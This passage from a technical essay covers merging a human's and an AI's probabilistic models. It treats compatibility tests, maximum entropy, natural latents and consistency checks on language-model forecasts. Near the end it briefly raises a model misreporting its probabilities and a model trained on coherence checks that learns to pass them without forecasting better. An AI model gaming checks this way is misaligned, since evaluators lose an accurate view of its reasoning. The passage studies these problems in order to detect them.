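When one joint model fits both sources, many others usually fit too, and they can answer the same question differently. The existence of a joint model therefore proves little, and even two models with nothing linking them always have one.

### What the pieces leave open

Take again the doctor's judgement of distress X, the blood marker Y and the AI's state Z, but without the hospital's log. Each variable is 1 half the time. The doctor's piece has X = Y with probability 0.9, and the AI's piece has Y = Z with probability 0.9. If q_X, q_Y and q_Z are again the probabilities that X, Y or Z is the odd one out, then

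q_X + q_Y = 0.1 and q_Y + q_Z = 0.1,

so q_Y can be anything from 0 to 0.1. X differs from Z with probability q_X + q_Z = 0.2 − 2q_Y, so P(X = Z) can be anything from 0.8 to 1. If X and Z are independent given Y, then q_Y = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and P(X = Z) = 0.82. Since X and Z are each 1 half the time, P(X=1 | Z=1) equals P(X = Z). A patient in state 1 is therefore in distress with a probability between 0.8 and 1.

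For some patients the range is much wider. Of the patients with a low marker, 10% are in distress according to the doctor, and 10% are in state 1 according to the AI. These could be the same patients or entirely different ones. For a patient with a low marker who is in state 1, the probability of distress can therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

We can find such intervals by minimising and then maximising the quantity of interest under the constraints of the linear programme that decides compatibility. Every value in between is also possible, because a mixture of two joint distributions that fit the pieces fits them too. A conditional probability P(E | F) takes more work if the pieces don't fix P(F). We then choose a trial value c and check whether any joint distribution that fits the pieces has P(E and F) ≤ c · P(F), which is a linear condition. Repeating this with other values of c locates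 the lower end of the interval, and reversing the inequality locates the upper end. Gresele and colleagues found their ranges for counterfactual parameters with the same kind of calculation.

More records narrow the interval. If X = Z held with frequency 0.82 in the hospital's log, q_Y would have to be 0.01. The probability of distress for a patient with a low marker in state 1 would then lie between 0 and 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The log still wouldn't determine the exact probability, because q_Y covers two worlds and the 0.01 could be divided between them in different ways.

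### Joint models that recommend different actions

Suppose an AI has to decide whether to give a painkiller to patients with a low marker who are in state 1. The painkiller always relieves distress. The doctor values this relief at 10 and the side effects at −2 for anyone who takes the drug.

| Joint model | Probability of distress in these patients | Value of treating one |
|---|---|---|
| X and Z always agree | 1 | 8 |
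| X and Z are independent given Y | 0.1 | −1 |
| X and Z never both differ from Y | 0 | −2 |

All three joint models reproduce the doctor's model and the AI's exactly, and all use the doctor's values. Yet the doctor should give the painkiller under the first model but not under the other two. Records of all three variables could settle the choice, whereas more data on {X,Y} or {Y,Z} can't. The records would only need to cover patients with a low marker in state 1.

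Other decisions don't depend on the choice of joint model. If the AI treats everyone in state 1, whatever their marker, the value per patient is between 6 and 8, so treatment is better than no treatment in every joint model. To compare two actions, we should compute the interval for the difference between their values. For example, a second painkiller with side effects of −3 would be worth between 5 and 7. This interval overlaps with the first painkiller's, but the first painkiller is better by exactly 1 in every joint model.

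If the interval for the difference includes 0, we need a further rule. One option is to minimise the most we could lose by choosing wrongly. For patients with a low marker in state 1, we could lose at most 2 by treating and at most 8 by not treating, so under this rule we would treat them. If we instead assume that X and Z are independent given Y, we would not treat them.

### Markov extensions and maximum entropy

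That independence assumption can be generalized using the graph that joins variables recorded together. In this graph, a group of variables R separates A from B if every path from A to B goes through R. A joint distribution is Markov for the scheme if A and B are independent given R whenever R separates them. Vorob'ev (1963), in *Markov Measures and Markov Extensions*, proved that if the scheme is acyclic, pieces that agree on their overlaps have exactly one Markov joint distribution. The gluing formula builds this distribution.

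This choice assumes that variables which no source records together are related only through the variables recorded with them. In our example, the doctor and the AI would have to depart from the marker independently of each other. If both also responded to the patient's facial expression, for instance, that assumption would be false and they would agree in more than 82% of cases.

The principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes proposed in 1957, selects the joint distribution with the largest entropy, H = −Σ P(w) log P(w). There is only one, because an equal mixture of two different distributions with the same entropy always has a higher entropy. If the scheme is acyclic, the result is Vorob'ev's Markov extension. For {X,Y} and {Y,Z},

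H(X,Y,Z) = H(X,Y) + H(Z | X,Y) ≤ H(X,Y) + H(Z | Y).

The pieces determine the right side, and the two sides are equal exactly when X and Z are independent given Y. In our example, the entropy is 1.94 bits with this independence, 1.92 bits if X and Z never both differ from Y, and 1.47 bits if X and Z always agree. Maximum entropy also selects a joint distribution for compatible pieces on a cyclic scheme, where Vorob'ev's theorem doesn't apply.

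Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and Janzing (2021), in *Obtaining Causal Information by Merging Datasets with MAXENT*, write the solution as

P(w) = exp(Σ λ_k f_k(w) − α).

Each f_k is a function of the variables in one piece, λ_k is its weight, and α makes the probabilities sum to 1. This form gives an argument for the principle. The average of log P(w), a common score for predictions, depends only on the averages of the f_k, which the pieces fix. So the maximum-entropy distribution gets the same average score whichever compatible joint distribution is true. Any other choice scores worse than this when the maximum-entropy distribution is true. But this guarantee applies to the logarithmic score, not to the doctor's values. In the painkiller example, maximum entropy leads us to withhold a treatment that might be worth 8.

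Garrido Mejia and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no variables, merging pairwise data in this way predicts a variable better than any single pair does. They state this for the likelihood of any fully observed case, but it can hold only on average. Suppose again that X = Z in 82% of the log, and that a distressed patient has a low marker while the AI is in state 1. The merged prediction puts the probability of distress at 10%, whereas a prediction from the AI's state alone puts it at 82%.

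Maximum entropy also depends on how finely the joint model divides its worlds. In the first example, where pain has probability 0.30 and a high marker has probability 0.40, it makes the two independent, so they occur together with probability 0.12. If we divide "pain, high marker" into two subtypes that neither source mentions, that probability rises to about 0.155, although we have learned nothing new about patients. This is awkward for a common refinement because someone has to decide how much detail it should contain.

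### When the default contradicts the causes

The Markov extension can conflict with a causal claim that another joint model of the same data satisfies. Let T be a treatment, G a genotype and R recovery, each equal to 1 half the time. One dataset has T = R in 75% of patients, and another has G = R in 75%. The Markov extension, which maximises entropy, makes T and G independent given R, so they agree in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of patients. But if the treatment was randomised, T and G must be independent causes of recovery, so they agree in only 50% of patients.

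This causal claim leaves only one joint distribution. T and G differ in half the patients, which is consistent with the pieces only if R never differs from both T and G. So everyone with both the treatment and the genotype recovers, nobody with neither recovers, and half of the other patients recover. In the maximum-entropy distribution, only 90% of those with both recover.

Causal maximum entropy avoids the conflict by first maximising the entropy of the causes, using only the data about them, and then maximising the entropy of the effect given its causes. Janzing's *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) gives another reason for this order. Suppose we know only the means, variances and covariance of a yes-or-no variable and a real-valued one. Ordinary maximum entropy makes the real-valued variable a mixture of two normal distributions, one for each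 value of the yes-or-no variable. This is odd if the real-valued variable is the cause, because we could then infer from its distribution how the effect depends on it.

We can also use maximum entropy to look for causes. Garrido Mejia and colleagues imagine that separate studies report depression rates by region, by age and by sex, and that another gives the age and sex of each region's residents. If we know that depression affects none of the other variables, then residence has no direct effect on depression exactly when the weights λ for residence and depression are zero. This result assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that all the data come from one population, and that no weight is zero by coincidence. It also requires the depression rate for each combination of age and sex, which the studies in the example don't provide. With pairwise data alone, every direct link still gets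 a nonzero weight, but some pairs without a direct link may also get nonzero weights.

In their later work on experiments, Garrido Mejia and colleagues simulated 200 random versions of a system with five potential causes and estimated the effect of setting two of the causes at once. The errors were around 5%, even with data on one cause at a time, and data from experiments gave about the same accuracy as ordinary records. The size of the error depends on the simulated systems, and it can be far larger, as in the earlier example of two fair coins.

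### Learning a causal model from many small datasets

Another way to narrow the choice is to consider only a small class of causal models. We saw that the chain X → Y → Z permits only one joint distribution. Janzing generalises this by treating the merging of datasets as a learning problem. The task might be, for example, to predict whether two variables are independent given a third. Each dataset shows this for some variables, and a causal graph predicts it for the others.

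How far we can trust these predictions depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of graphs. This is the largest number h of questions for which the class can produce all 2^h patterns of answers. If h is small, a graph from the class is unlikely to match many test results by chance.

When n normally distributed variables lie on a single path and no variable has two arrows pointing to it, the correlation between any two variables is the product of the correlations between neighbors along the path from one to the other. The same rule holds in our example, where 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 corresponds to P(X = Z) = 0.82. We can therefore give each variable a plus or a minus so that two variables correlate positively exactly when their signs match. There are at most 2ⁿ ways to assign the signs, so h is at most n, while there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to predict.

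Suppose a graph gives wrong answers for a fraction L of k randomly chosen questions. With probability at least 1 − η, its expected error on further questions is at most

L + 2√[(h(ln(2k/h) + 1) − ln(η/9))/k].

Janzing applies this to polytrees, graphs that contain no loop even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. Their VC dimension h is at most n(log₂n + 1) for n variables. He estimates that keeping the square root below 0.1 with η = 0.1 takes fewer tests than there are triples of variables once there are more than about 40 variables. Putting his limit on h into the formula raises that threshold to nearly 120. Even then, the graph could be wrong on 20% of new questions. The bound therefore guarantees very little for a human and an AI with a few dozen variables.

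The bound also assumes that the tested questions are a random sample of all the questions we care about, and adding more variables wouldn't make this true. Janzing concedes that real datasets are rarely like this and that he has no formal answer to the objection. Our sample is clearly biased, because the doctor's data relate the doctor's terms to one another and the AI's data relate the AI's variables to one another, but we want to answer questions about pairs with one variable from each vocabulary. We could make the assumption more reasonable by randomly choosing some of these pairs and recording both variables in each pair together.

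### Natural latents

Sometimes the observations already determine a human term, which settles its relation to an AI variable. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when this happens for latents, the unobserved variables that a model uses to explain observations. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observables, O₁ and O₂, but may explain them with different latents. Here the agents are a human with latent L_H and an AI with latent L_A.

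A latent satisfies *mediation* if O₁ and O₂ are independent given its value, and *redundancy* if either observable alone determines it. A natural latent satisfies both. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be determined from either of two distant portions of the gas, and the detailed states of those portions are independent given the temperature.

Their main theorem is that if L_A satisfies mediation and L_H satisfies redundancy, then L_H is a function of L_A. Redundancy means that L_H = f₁(O₁) = f₂(O₂), and mediation means that O₁ and O₂ are independent given L_A. So for any fixed value of L_A, f₁(O₁) and f₂(O₂) are independent. They are also always equal, and two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of L_A therefore determines a single value of L_H.

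If the human wants this guarantee for every latent the AI might use, redundancy is also necessary. The AI could use O₁ as its latent, since O₁ and O₂ are independent once O₁ is known. L_H must then be a function of O₁ and, by the same argument, of O₂.

The theorem also has an approximate version. Let ε_med measure, in bits, how far O₁ and O₂ are from being independent given L_A. Let ε_red be an upper limit on the conditional entropies H(L_H | O₁) and H(L_H | O₂). Then

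H(L_H | L_A) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, then does the same again. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med = 0. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The bias therefore determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits. For a yes-or-no variable, the error rate of the best guess is at most half the entropy in bits, so guessing the first median from the bias fails at most 6% of the time.

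### How often the conditions hold

A single medical reading is rarely this reliable. Suppose a patient is in distress all day with probability 1/2, and a morning reading and an evening reading each detect the distress with some accuracy. Suppose also that the AI's latent satisfies mediation exactly.

| Accuracy of each reading | ε_red (bits) | Bound on H(L_H given L_A) | Most often the best guess can be wrong |
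|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.938 | 47% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.162 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 1% |

When each reading is 90% accurate, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, since a fair yes-or-no variable has only 1 bit of entropy. Combining readings helps. With eleven readings in the morning and eleven in the evening, all with independent errors, the majority in each group is wrong in only about 0.03% of cases. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* applies the same idea to the general properties of dogs, which one can estimate from any large random group of dogs.

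But errors that all the readings share don't average out. Some patients hide their distress, and may do so both morning and evening. All 22 readings will then agree on whether the patient shows distress, so visible distress may be a natural latent while distress itself is not. If the doctor cares about distress itself, even a perfect translation of the latent misses the patients who hide it.

An exact natural latent that takes more than one value requires some combinations of values of O₁ and O₂ to have zero probability, which is another reason exact natural latents are rare. If every combination had positive probability, f₁(O₁) could equal f₂(O₂) in all of them only if both functions were constant. The discussion under *Natural Latents: The Math* calls these zero probabilities "extremely load-bearing".

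The two agents also have to make the same predictions about O₁ and O₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* warns that a close match may not be enough. Suppose the AI expects O₁ and O₂ to be the same random string of 1,000 bits, while the human gives this a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and otherwise expects two independent strings. If the AI is right, the human needs at most 50 extra bits to describe the observations, or 5% more than the AI. Yet the whole string is a natural latent in the AI's model, while the two observables are almost independent in the human's model. Commenters on the post questioned whether agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way, and one doubted that natural latents should survive every small update.

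*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* gives a way to check for this problem. If a latent remains approximately natural when we change the weights in an average of several predictive models, it is approximately natural in each model separately. We could therefore average the human's and the AI's predictions about O₁ and O₂, vary the weights, and see whether the latent still satisfies mediation and redundancy. In the example with the strings, the latent would fail this test as soon as the human's model had substantial weight.

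## Detecting incompatibility from samples and elicited answers

So far, we have tested compatibility assuming that every probability in the pieces is exact. In practice, a doctor's figures may come from a few hundred patients, and an AI's only from its answers to questions. Both contain errors, and a small error can leave the linear programme without a solution.

### Why raw estimates almost never fit

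Let X, Y and Z be independent fair coins, so the three pieces of the triangle are compatible. Suppose we estimate each piece from a separate sample of 200 patients. The linear programme then has a solution only if the human's sample and the AI's sample contain the same number of high markers, which happens about 4% of the time. The pieces must also match exactly on X and on Z, and all three matches occur together about once in 16,000 attempts. The programme therefore almost always fails to find a joint distribution, although one exists.

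We could adjust the estimates until they agree on the overlaps, but sampling errors can also violate the inequality for the cycle. In the triangle where X = Y and Y = Z each have probability 0.9 and X = Z has probability 0.8, the pieces are only just compatible, because P(X ≠ Z) equals P(X ≠ Y) + P(Y ≠ Z). Even if the estimates agree on every overlap, the estimate of P(X ≠ Z) will exceed the estimated sum in about half of all samples.

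A failed linear programme on raw estimates therefore does not by itself prove incompatibility. We also need to know how far the estimates are from being compatible, and how far chance alone could have moved them.

### The incompatibility index

Berrett and Samworth measure the distance with an incompatibility index between 0 and 1. It is the smallest share ε that we must set aside from every piece for the rest to be compatible. More exactly, it is the smallest ε for which we can write each piece as

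P_S = (1 − ε) Q_S + ε T_S,

where the distributions Q_S are compatible with one another and the T_S can be anything. The index is 0 exactly when the pieces are compatible. It is 1 when every world contains a combination of values to which some piece gives probability zero, as in the triangle where X always equals Y, Y always equals Z, and X always differs from Z.

Berrett and Samworth prove that if Y is binary and the pieces of a triangle agree on their overlaps, the index is twice the largest violation of the exact test for such triangles, or 0 if the pieces pass. For the doctor, the AI and the hospital's log, with agreements of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the test requires a probability of at least 0.40 that X and Z are both 1, but in the log that probability is 0.35. No other violation is larger, so the index is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

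We can check this by splitting each piece:

| Piece | Event | Probability | Compatible part | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's | X = Y | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Human's | X ≠ Y | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| AI's | Y = Z | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| AI's | Y ≠ Z | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Log | X = Z | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Log | X ≠ Z | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The compatible part assigns probability 0.7 to worlds where all three variables agree, 0.1 to worlds where only X differs from the other two, and 0.1 to worlds where only Z does. The remaining 0.1, which we set aside, is the extreme conflict in which X = Y, Y = Z and X ≠ Z.

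This split shows that the index is at most 0.1, and a certificate of incompatibility shows that it is at least 0.1. The certificate is a set of weights, each at least −1, that give no world a negative score. For any such weights, the negative of the average score, divided by the number of pieces, is a lower bound on the index, and the best weights make the bound exact. Here we give −1 to "X = Y", "Y = Z" and "X ≠ Z", and 2 to their opposites. Worlds in which Y is the odd one out score 6, and all others score 0. The pieces contribute −0.7, −0.7 and 1.1 to the average score, which is −0.3, so the lower bound is 0.3/3 = 0.1.

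### A test for sampled pieces

Berrett and Samworth developed the index to test whether the entries missing from a dataset are missing completely at random, meaning that the gaps are unrelated to the values. If so, each group of records with the same gaps is a fair sample of the same population, and the pieces estimated from these groups are compatible apart from sampling error. The same test works for pieces from a human, an AI and a log if each piece comes from its own independent sample.

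The test computes the index of the estimated pieces with a linear programme and rejects compatibility if the result is at least

C = ½ Σ √((k_S − 1)/n_S) + √(½ ln(1/α) · Σ 1/n_S).

Here k_S is the number of entries in the table for piece S, n_S is the number of records behind it, and α is the false-alarm probability we are willing to accept. The first term is an upper limit on the average index that sampling error alone produces in compatible pieces. The second term allows for chance variation above that average, which is rarely large because changing a single record in piece S moves the index by at most 1/n_S. The limit on false alarms holds for samples of any size.

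With three yes-or-no variables, n records per piece and α = 5%, the threshold is about 4.7/√n. For n = 200 this is 0.33, so the test would usually miss our conflict, whose index is 0.1. Berrett and Samworth also prove that the test misses a conflict at most 5% of the time if the true index is at least twice this threshold. An index of 0.1 meets this condition with about 8,900 records per piece. These are worst-case guarantees, and smaller samples will often be enough.

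Berrett and Samworth define the separation rate through the smallest index at which some test can keep the worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a miss to a total of at most 1/2. The test above shows that this index shrinks at least as fast as √(k/n), where k is the number of entries in the largest table. For a triangle in which X has r values, Z has s values and Y has two, a second threshold improves the bound from √(rs/n) to √((r + s)/n), and no test can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If X and Z are both grades from 0 to 10, rs is 121 and r + s is 22. However, the second threshold has such large constants that, for three yes-or-no variables, it stays above 1, the largest possible index, until each piece has about half a million records.

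For practical use, they suggest a bootstrap. The programme that computes the index also returns the compatible pieces Q_S. The bootstrap draws 99 new sets of samples from these pieces, computes the index of each set, and rejects compatibility at the 5% level if at most four of the 99 indices are at least as large as the observed one.

They compared this version with a 1982 test by Fuchs, which needs some complete records. One simulation used 200 records for each pair of variables in a triangle, and Fuchs's test also used 200 complete records. Two of the variables were binary, and the third had two, four or six values. Over 5,000 repetitions per setting, both tests controlled the rate of false alarms, but the bootstrap detected real conflicts more often, and its advantage grew as the third variable had more values.

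Another simulation used five yes-or-no variables and five pieces, each with 500 records of four of the variables. Any three variables looked like independent fair coins, so only the four-variable tables could reveal the conflict. The true index ranged from 0 to about 0.19. Fuchs's test gave too many false alarms, even with 200 complete records, while the bootstrap kept the false alarm rate at the intended level.

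On an acyclic scheme we don't need the index, because marginals that agree on their overlaps are compatible. We can check this agreement with ordinary two-sample tests, and with a join tree we only need to compare neighbours. The scheme {X,Y}, {Y,Z}, {Z,W} needs two comparisons, so we would test each at 2.5% to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%. Suppose 110 of the doctor's 200 patients have a high marker, but only 90 of the AI's 200 do. Chance produces a difference this large nearly 5% of the time, which is above the 2.5% threshold, so we would not reject compatibility on this evidence.

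### False hypotheses that no test can detect

Suppose the doctor's patients are all women and the AI's are all men, but 40% of each group have a high marker. The hypothesis that both pieces describe one population may be badly wrong, since a high marker might usually go with distress in women and rarely in men. But {X,Y} and {Y,Z} have a joint distribution whenever they agree on the distribution of Y, so we can't detect the difference from the two pieces.

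Berrett and Samworth prove that this holds in general. If a hypothesis of this kind is false but the pieces are compatible, no test can reject it more often than the test's false alarm rate. Because the pieces are compatible, some joint distribution fits them all. If each source drew its patients at random from a population with that distribution, its records would have the same distribution as the real ones, so no calculation on the records can distinguish the two situations. In their simplest example, we measure a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 but lose every negative value. The remaining data look exactly like those from a quantity that is never negative, with half of the values lost at random.

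Passing the test therefore supports, at best, the claim that some joint distribution fits the pieces, not that a joint model is true. With small samples even this support is weak, because a real conflict could easily stay below the threshold. More records of the same kind will eventually reveal any conflict among the pieces. Detecting a false hypothesis whose pieces are compatible requires new combinations of variables, such as records of X, Y and Z together for women and for men.

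### Causal graphs learned on overlapping sets of variables

Causal claims can fail a similar test. A causal discovery algorithm takes records and returns a causal graph. In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) run such an algorithm on all the variables and then on several subsets of them, and check whether the resulting graphs are compatible.

In their opening example, a common algorithm infers that X causes Y when it analyses them with a third variable Z₁, but that Y causes X when it analyses them with Z₂ instead. Setting X would change Y under the first graph but not under the second, so we can tell without an experiment that at least one graph is wrong. Collecting more records would not have removed the conflict, because it comes from a coincidence in the true distribution, where Y and Z₂ are independent although the true graph connects them.

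If the algorithm's assumptions hold for every subset of variables, its graphs are provably compatible once it has enough data. Incompatible graphs therefore indicate a broken assumption or a sampling error. Compatible graphs are harder to interpret. For example, an algorithm could rank the variables by some simple criterion, draw every arrow that ranking allows, and add a two-headed arrow between every pair. Its graphs would always be compatible because none of them can be used to predict the effect of any intervention.

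Two proposed scores measure the degree of conflict. The graphical score projects the full graph onto each subset of variables, leaving out the other variables by rules similar to those for merging graphs, and counts the arrows that differ from the graph learned on that subset. The interventional score considers all pairs of variables for which at least one graph implies a claim that could be tested in this way, and gives the share of those pairs for which the graphs differ about the effect of one variable on the other. The interventional score applies only to linear models.

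To test the interventional score, they generated 100 datasets from linear models that met the assumptions of an algorithm called RCD. Many of the graphs still conflicted. Datasets with worse scores tended to have more wrong arrows in the full graph, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the number of arrows in the true graph. They then used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm. The setting with the better score produced the more accurate graph for 68% of the datasets and the less accurate one for 28%. On a well-known set of biological measurements, every algorithm they tried did poorly. The score was medium to bad in two of four cases, and the graphs were most accurate in the other two.

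Faller and colleagues can't say what score is good enough. The test also evaluates the algorithm rather than a particular graph, so the full graph may be correct even if the algorithm goes wrong on some subset of variables. To apply the test to a human's graph and an AI's, we need a full graph learned from records of both sets of variables together. If we built the full graph by merging the two graphs, its projections would match them by design, and the comparison couldn't detect incompatibility.

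### Asking a model for its probabilities

Often we have neither the AI's data nor its equations, and know its model only through its answers. We can still estimate pieces and test them:

1. Choose questions that close a cycle, such as one about X and Y, one about Y and Z, and one about X and Z. Ask about each variable alone as well, so that we can distinguish a disagreement on an overlap from a conflict around the cycle.
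2. Ask each question in a separate session. Otherwise the AI can adjust later answers to fit earlier ones, and we learn only that it can keep one conversation consistent.
3. Repeat each question in different wordings.
4. Use a linear programme to search for a set of bets at the stated probabilities that gains for certain.

For example, suppose we ask an AI for the probabilities that X differs from Y, that Y differs from Z, and that X differs from Z. Averaged over twelve wordings, its answers are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.28. Betting against these averages gains at least 0.28 − 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.06. If individual answers vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.06, the standard error of this gain is 0.06 × √3/√12 = 0.03, so the gain is only two standard errors above zero. If 48 wordings gave the same averages, the gain would be four standard errors above zero.

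Searching for the best bets makes noise look like incoherence. We can always choose not to bet, so the largest sure gain is never negative. Noisy answers from a coherent model will therefore usually allow a small gain. One remedy is to use half the answers to find the bets and the other half to calculate what those bets would gain. If the model's average answers are coherent, the expected gain calculated this way is zero or less.

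If each wording gives coherent probabilities, their averages over wordings are coherent too, because a mixture of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. So, apart from sampling error, a conflict in the averages means that at least one wording gives conflicting answers. But averaging can hide a conflict if different wordings err in opposite directions.

### Consistency checks on language models

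This approach to testing language models goes back to work on forecasting, where nobody can score a prediction until the outcome is known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks, including that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 and that P(A) · P(B | A) equals P(A and B). They asked the questions separately and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee if the answers were market prices. They counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as bad as answering 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation.

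OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks and 41% of the conditional probability checks on questions taken from prediction markets. Forecasters that did worse on the conditional check also tended to make less accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. The negation check was a poor guide to accuracy, with corresponding correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. These correlations are uncertain because only a small number of forecasters were tested.

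One attempt to repair the answers involved asking related questions and moving the forecasts towards consistency. The repaired forecasts did better on the check used for the repair, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks.

Each of these checks compares a few related statements. Our triangle would pass every check that involves only two of its variables, so to catch such a conflict we have to test all the answers together. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) does this with a linear programme, using 365,100 answers from 15 models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes the same calculation and notes that it needs no record of what happened.

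In the basic experiment, a model receives a stock's returns over the past 60 days and estimates the probability that the next return will fall in a given range. The four ranges can be combined into 14 events, and each question goes to a separate session. In one case the model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 for their union. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the union gains about 0.011 whatever happens. The largest sure gain per unit staked equals the smallest ε such that changing each stated probability by at most ε can make them all coherent.

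OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B did best, with an average gain of 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, with 0.199. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

Questions that link variables exposed more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks separately, combining the answers revealed no further incoherence, as expected for pieces with no shared variables. Adding questions about both stocks together raised the gain by 0.0024 on average, more than the average gain in the basic experiment. Linking several days also raised the gain. With three or more days, the questions covered every pair of days, forming a cycle. However, the gain alone doesn't show whether the answers disagreed on an overlap or conflicted around the cycle.

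Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on the law of total probability and also found incoherence. A model might read a news source's track record and estimate, in separate calls, the probability that a claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability of the claim if the source is careful and if it is careless. Suppose it answers 0.7 for the source being careful, 0.8 for the claim if the source is careful, and 0.3 for the claim if it is careless. The claim should then have probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If the model's direct answer is 0.62, the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is 0.13.

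Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from persistent incoherence. Noise is how much the gap typically varies from one wording to another. The persistent part is the typical size of the gap averaged over the three wordings, after subtracting the noise left in that average.

| Model | Average gap | Noise | Persistent part (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
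| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The persistent part can exceed the average gap because it is a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight, and because it covers only the repeated questions.

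Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but averaging over wordings would help GLM much more. The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, have average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. When the prompt stated every probability in a synthetic problem, all seven models were nearly coherent. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal and the claim combined several linked statements, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

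Within every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Part of this is unavoidable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong. When the gap was large, the worse estimate was usually the direct answer for Gemini, but more often the one calculated from the parts for Haiku and DeepSeek.

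Potash also compared each model's answers about interventions with the effect calculated from its answers about a common cause. Nearly all of these checks passed. But the prompts included a complete table of counts, so the models only had to do arithmetic. The result is therefore weak evidence that their causal beliefs are consistent when the prompt doesn't include the counts.

### Telling noise and misreporting from a real conflict

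If an AI's answers fail the test, the cause may be noise, answers that misreport the probabilities it otherwise uses, or a real incompatibility. Each responds differently to further questions:

| Cause | More wordings | A different kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | conflict shrinks | conflict shrinks once we average enough answers |
| Misreporting | conflict remains | conflict often changes or disappears |
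| Real incompatibility | conflict remains | conflict remains |

Rounding is a simple form of misreporting. If an AI rounds every answer to the nearest 0.05, each can be off by up to 0.025, so our three-question example could show a sure gain of up to 0.075 even if the unrounded probabilities are coherent. Rewording the questions may not help if the AI rounds every time. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places to limit this effect, but a model can still round its answer and print it as 0.4000.

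Context can also change the answers. In the experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant details in the prompt increased the sure gain up to tenfold. Adding a relevant news headline or instructions on how to forecast also increased it. Incoherence measured with one prompt may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model. The three wordings that Potash used are close paraphrases, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". A gap that persists across them is unlikely to be noise, but it could still be misreporting.

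We should also elicit the same probabilities with a different kind of question, such as a choice between bets or an estimate of how many of 1,000 patients would fit a description. We could also show the AI real patient records and ask separately, for each patient, whether X and Y differ, whether Y and Z differ, and whether X and Z differ. If the totals are compatible but the stated probabilities are not, the stated probabilities are a poor guide to how the AI judges patients, and we should build its pieces from the totals. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a model's responses may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. In that case we can only describe how it answers each kind of question.

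It is best to test each source alone before combining them. This applies to the doctor as well as the AI, because people's probability judgments are often incoherent. If the AI's answers conflict in every format, no single distribution fits them, so the AI has no world model in our sense to merge. If both sources pass alone but fail in combination with the log, the conflict is between the sources rather than within one of them.

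Training could make these tests less informative. *Revealed Rationality* proposes using the largest sure gain as a training penalty to push a model towards coherent answers. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. If we train on some cycles of questions, we should therefore test on others and compare the answers with real outcomes.

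## What to do when no joint model exists

If no joint model exists, we have to revise or drop at least one of the claims we tried to combine. That claim may be a probability, an exclusion in the correspondence, a causal claim, or the assumption that two sources use a word to mean the same variable. We can calculate how large each possible change would have to be, but this doesn't show which claim is false.

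### Finding the claims in conflict

A certificate of incompatibility narrows the search for a claim to change. In the patient example with the figures 0.85 and 0.15, the violated inequality was P_A(a3) ≤ P_H(distressed). The conflict comes from three claims: the doctor's probability of 0.15 for distressed, the AI's probability of 0.2 for a3, and the exclusion of comfortable patients from a3. Changing the split between a1 and a2 or the exclusion of distressed patients from a1 can't resolve it. After changing a claim, we should run the test again, because the pieces may violate other inequalities too.

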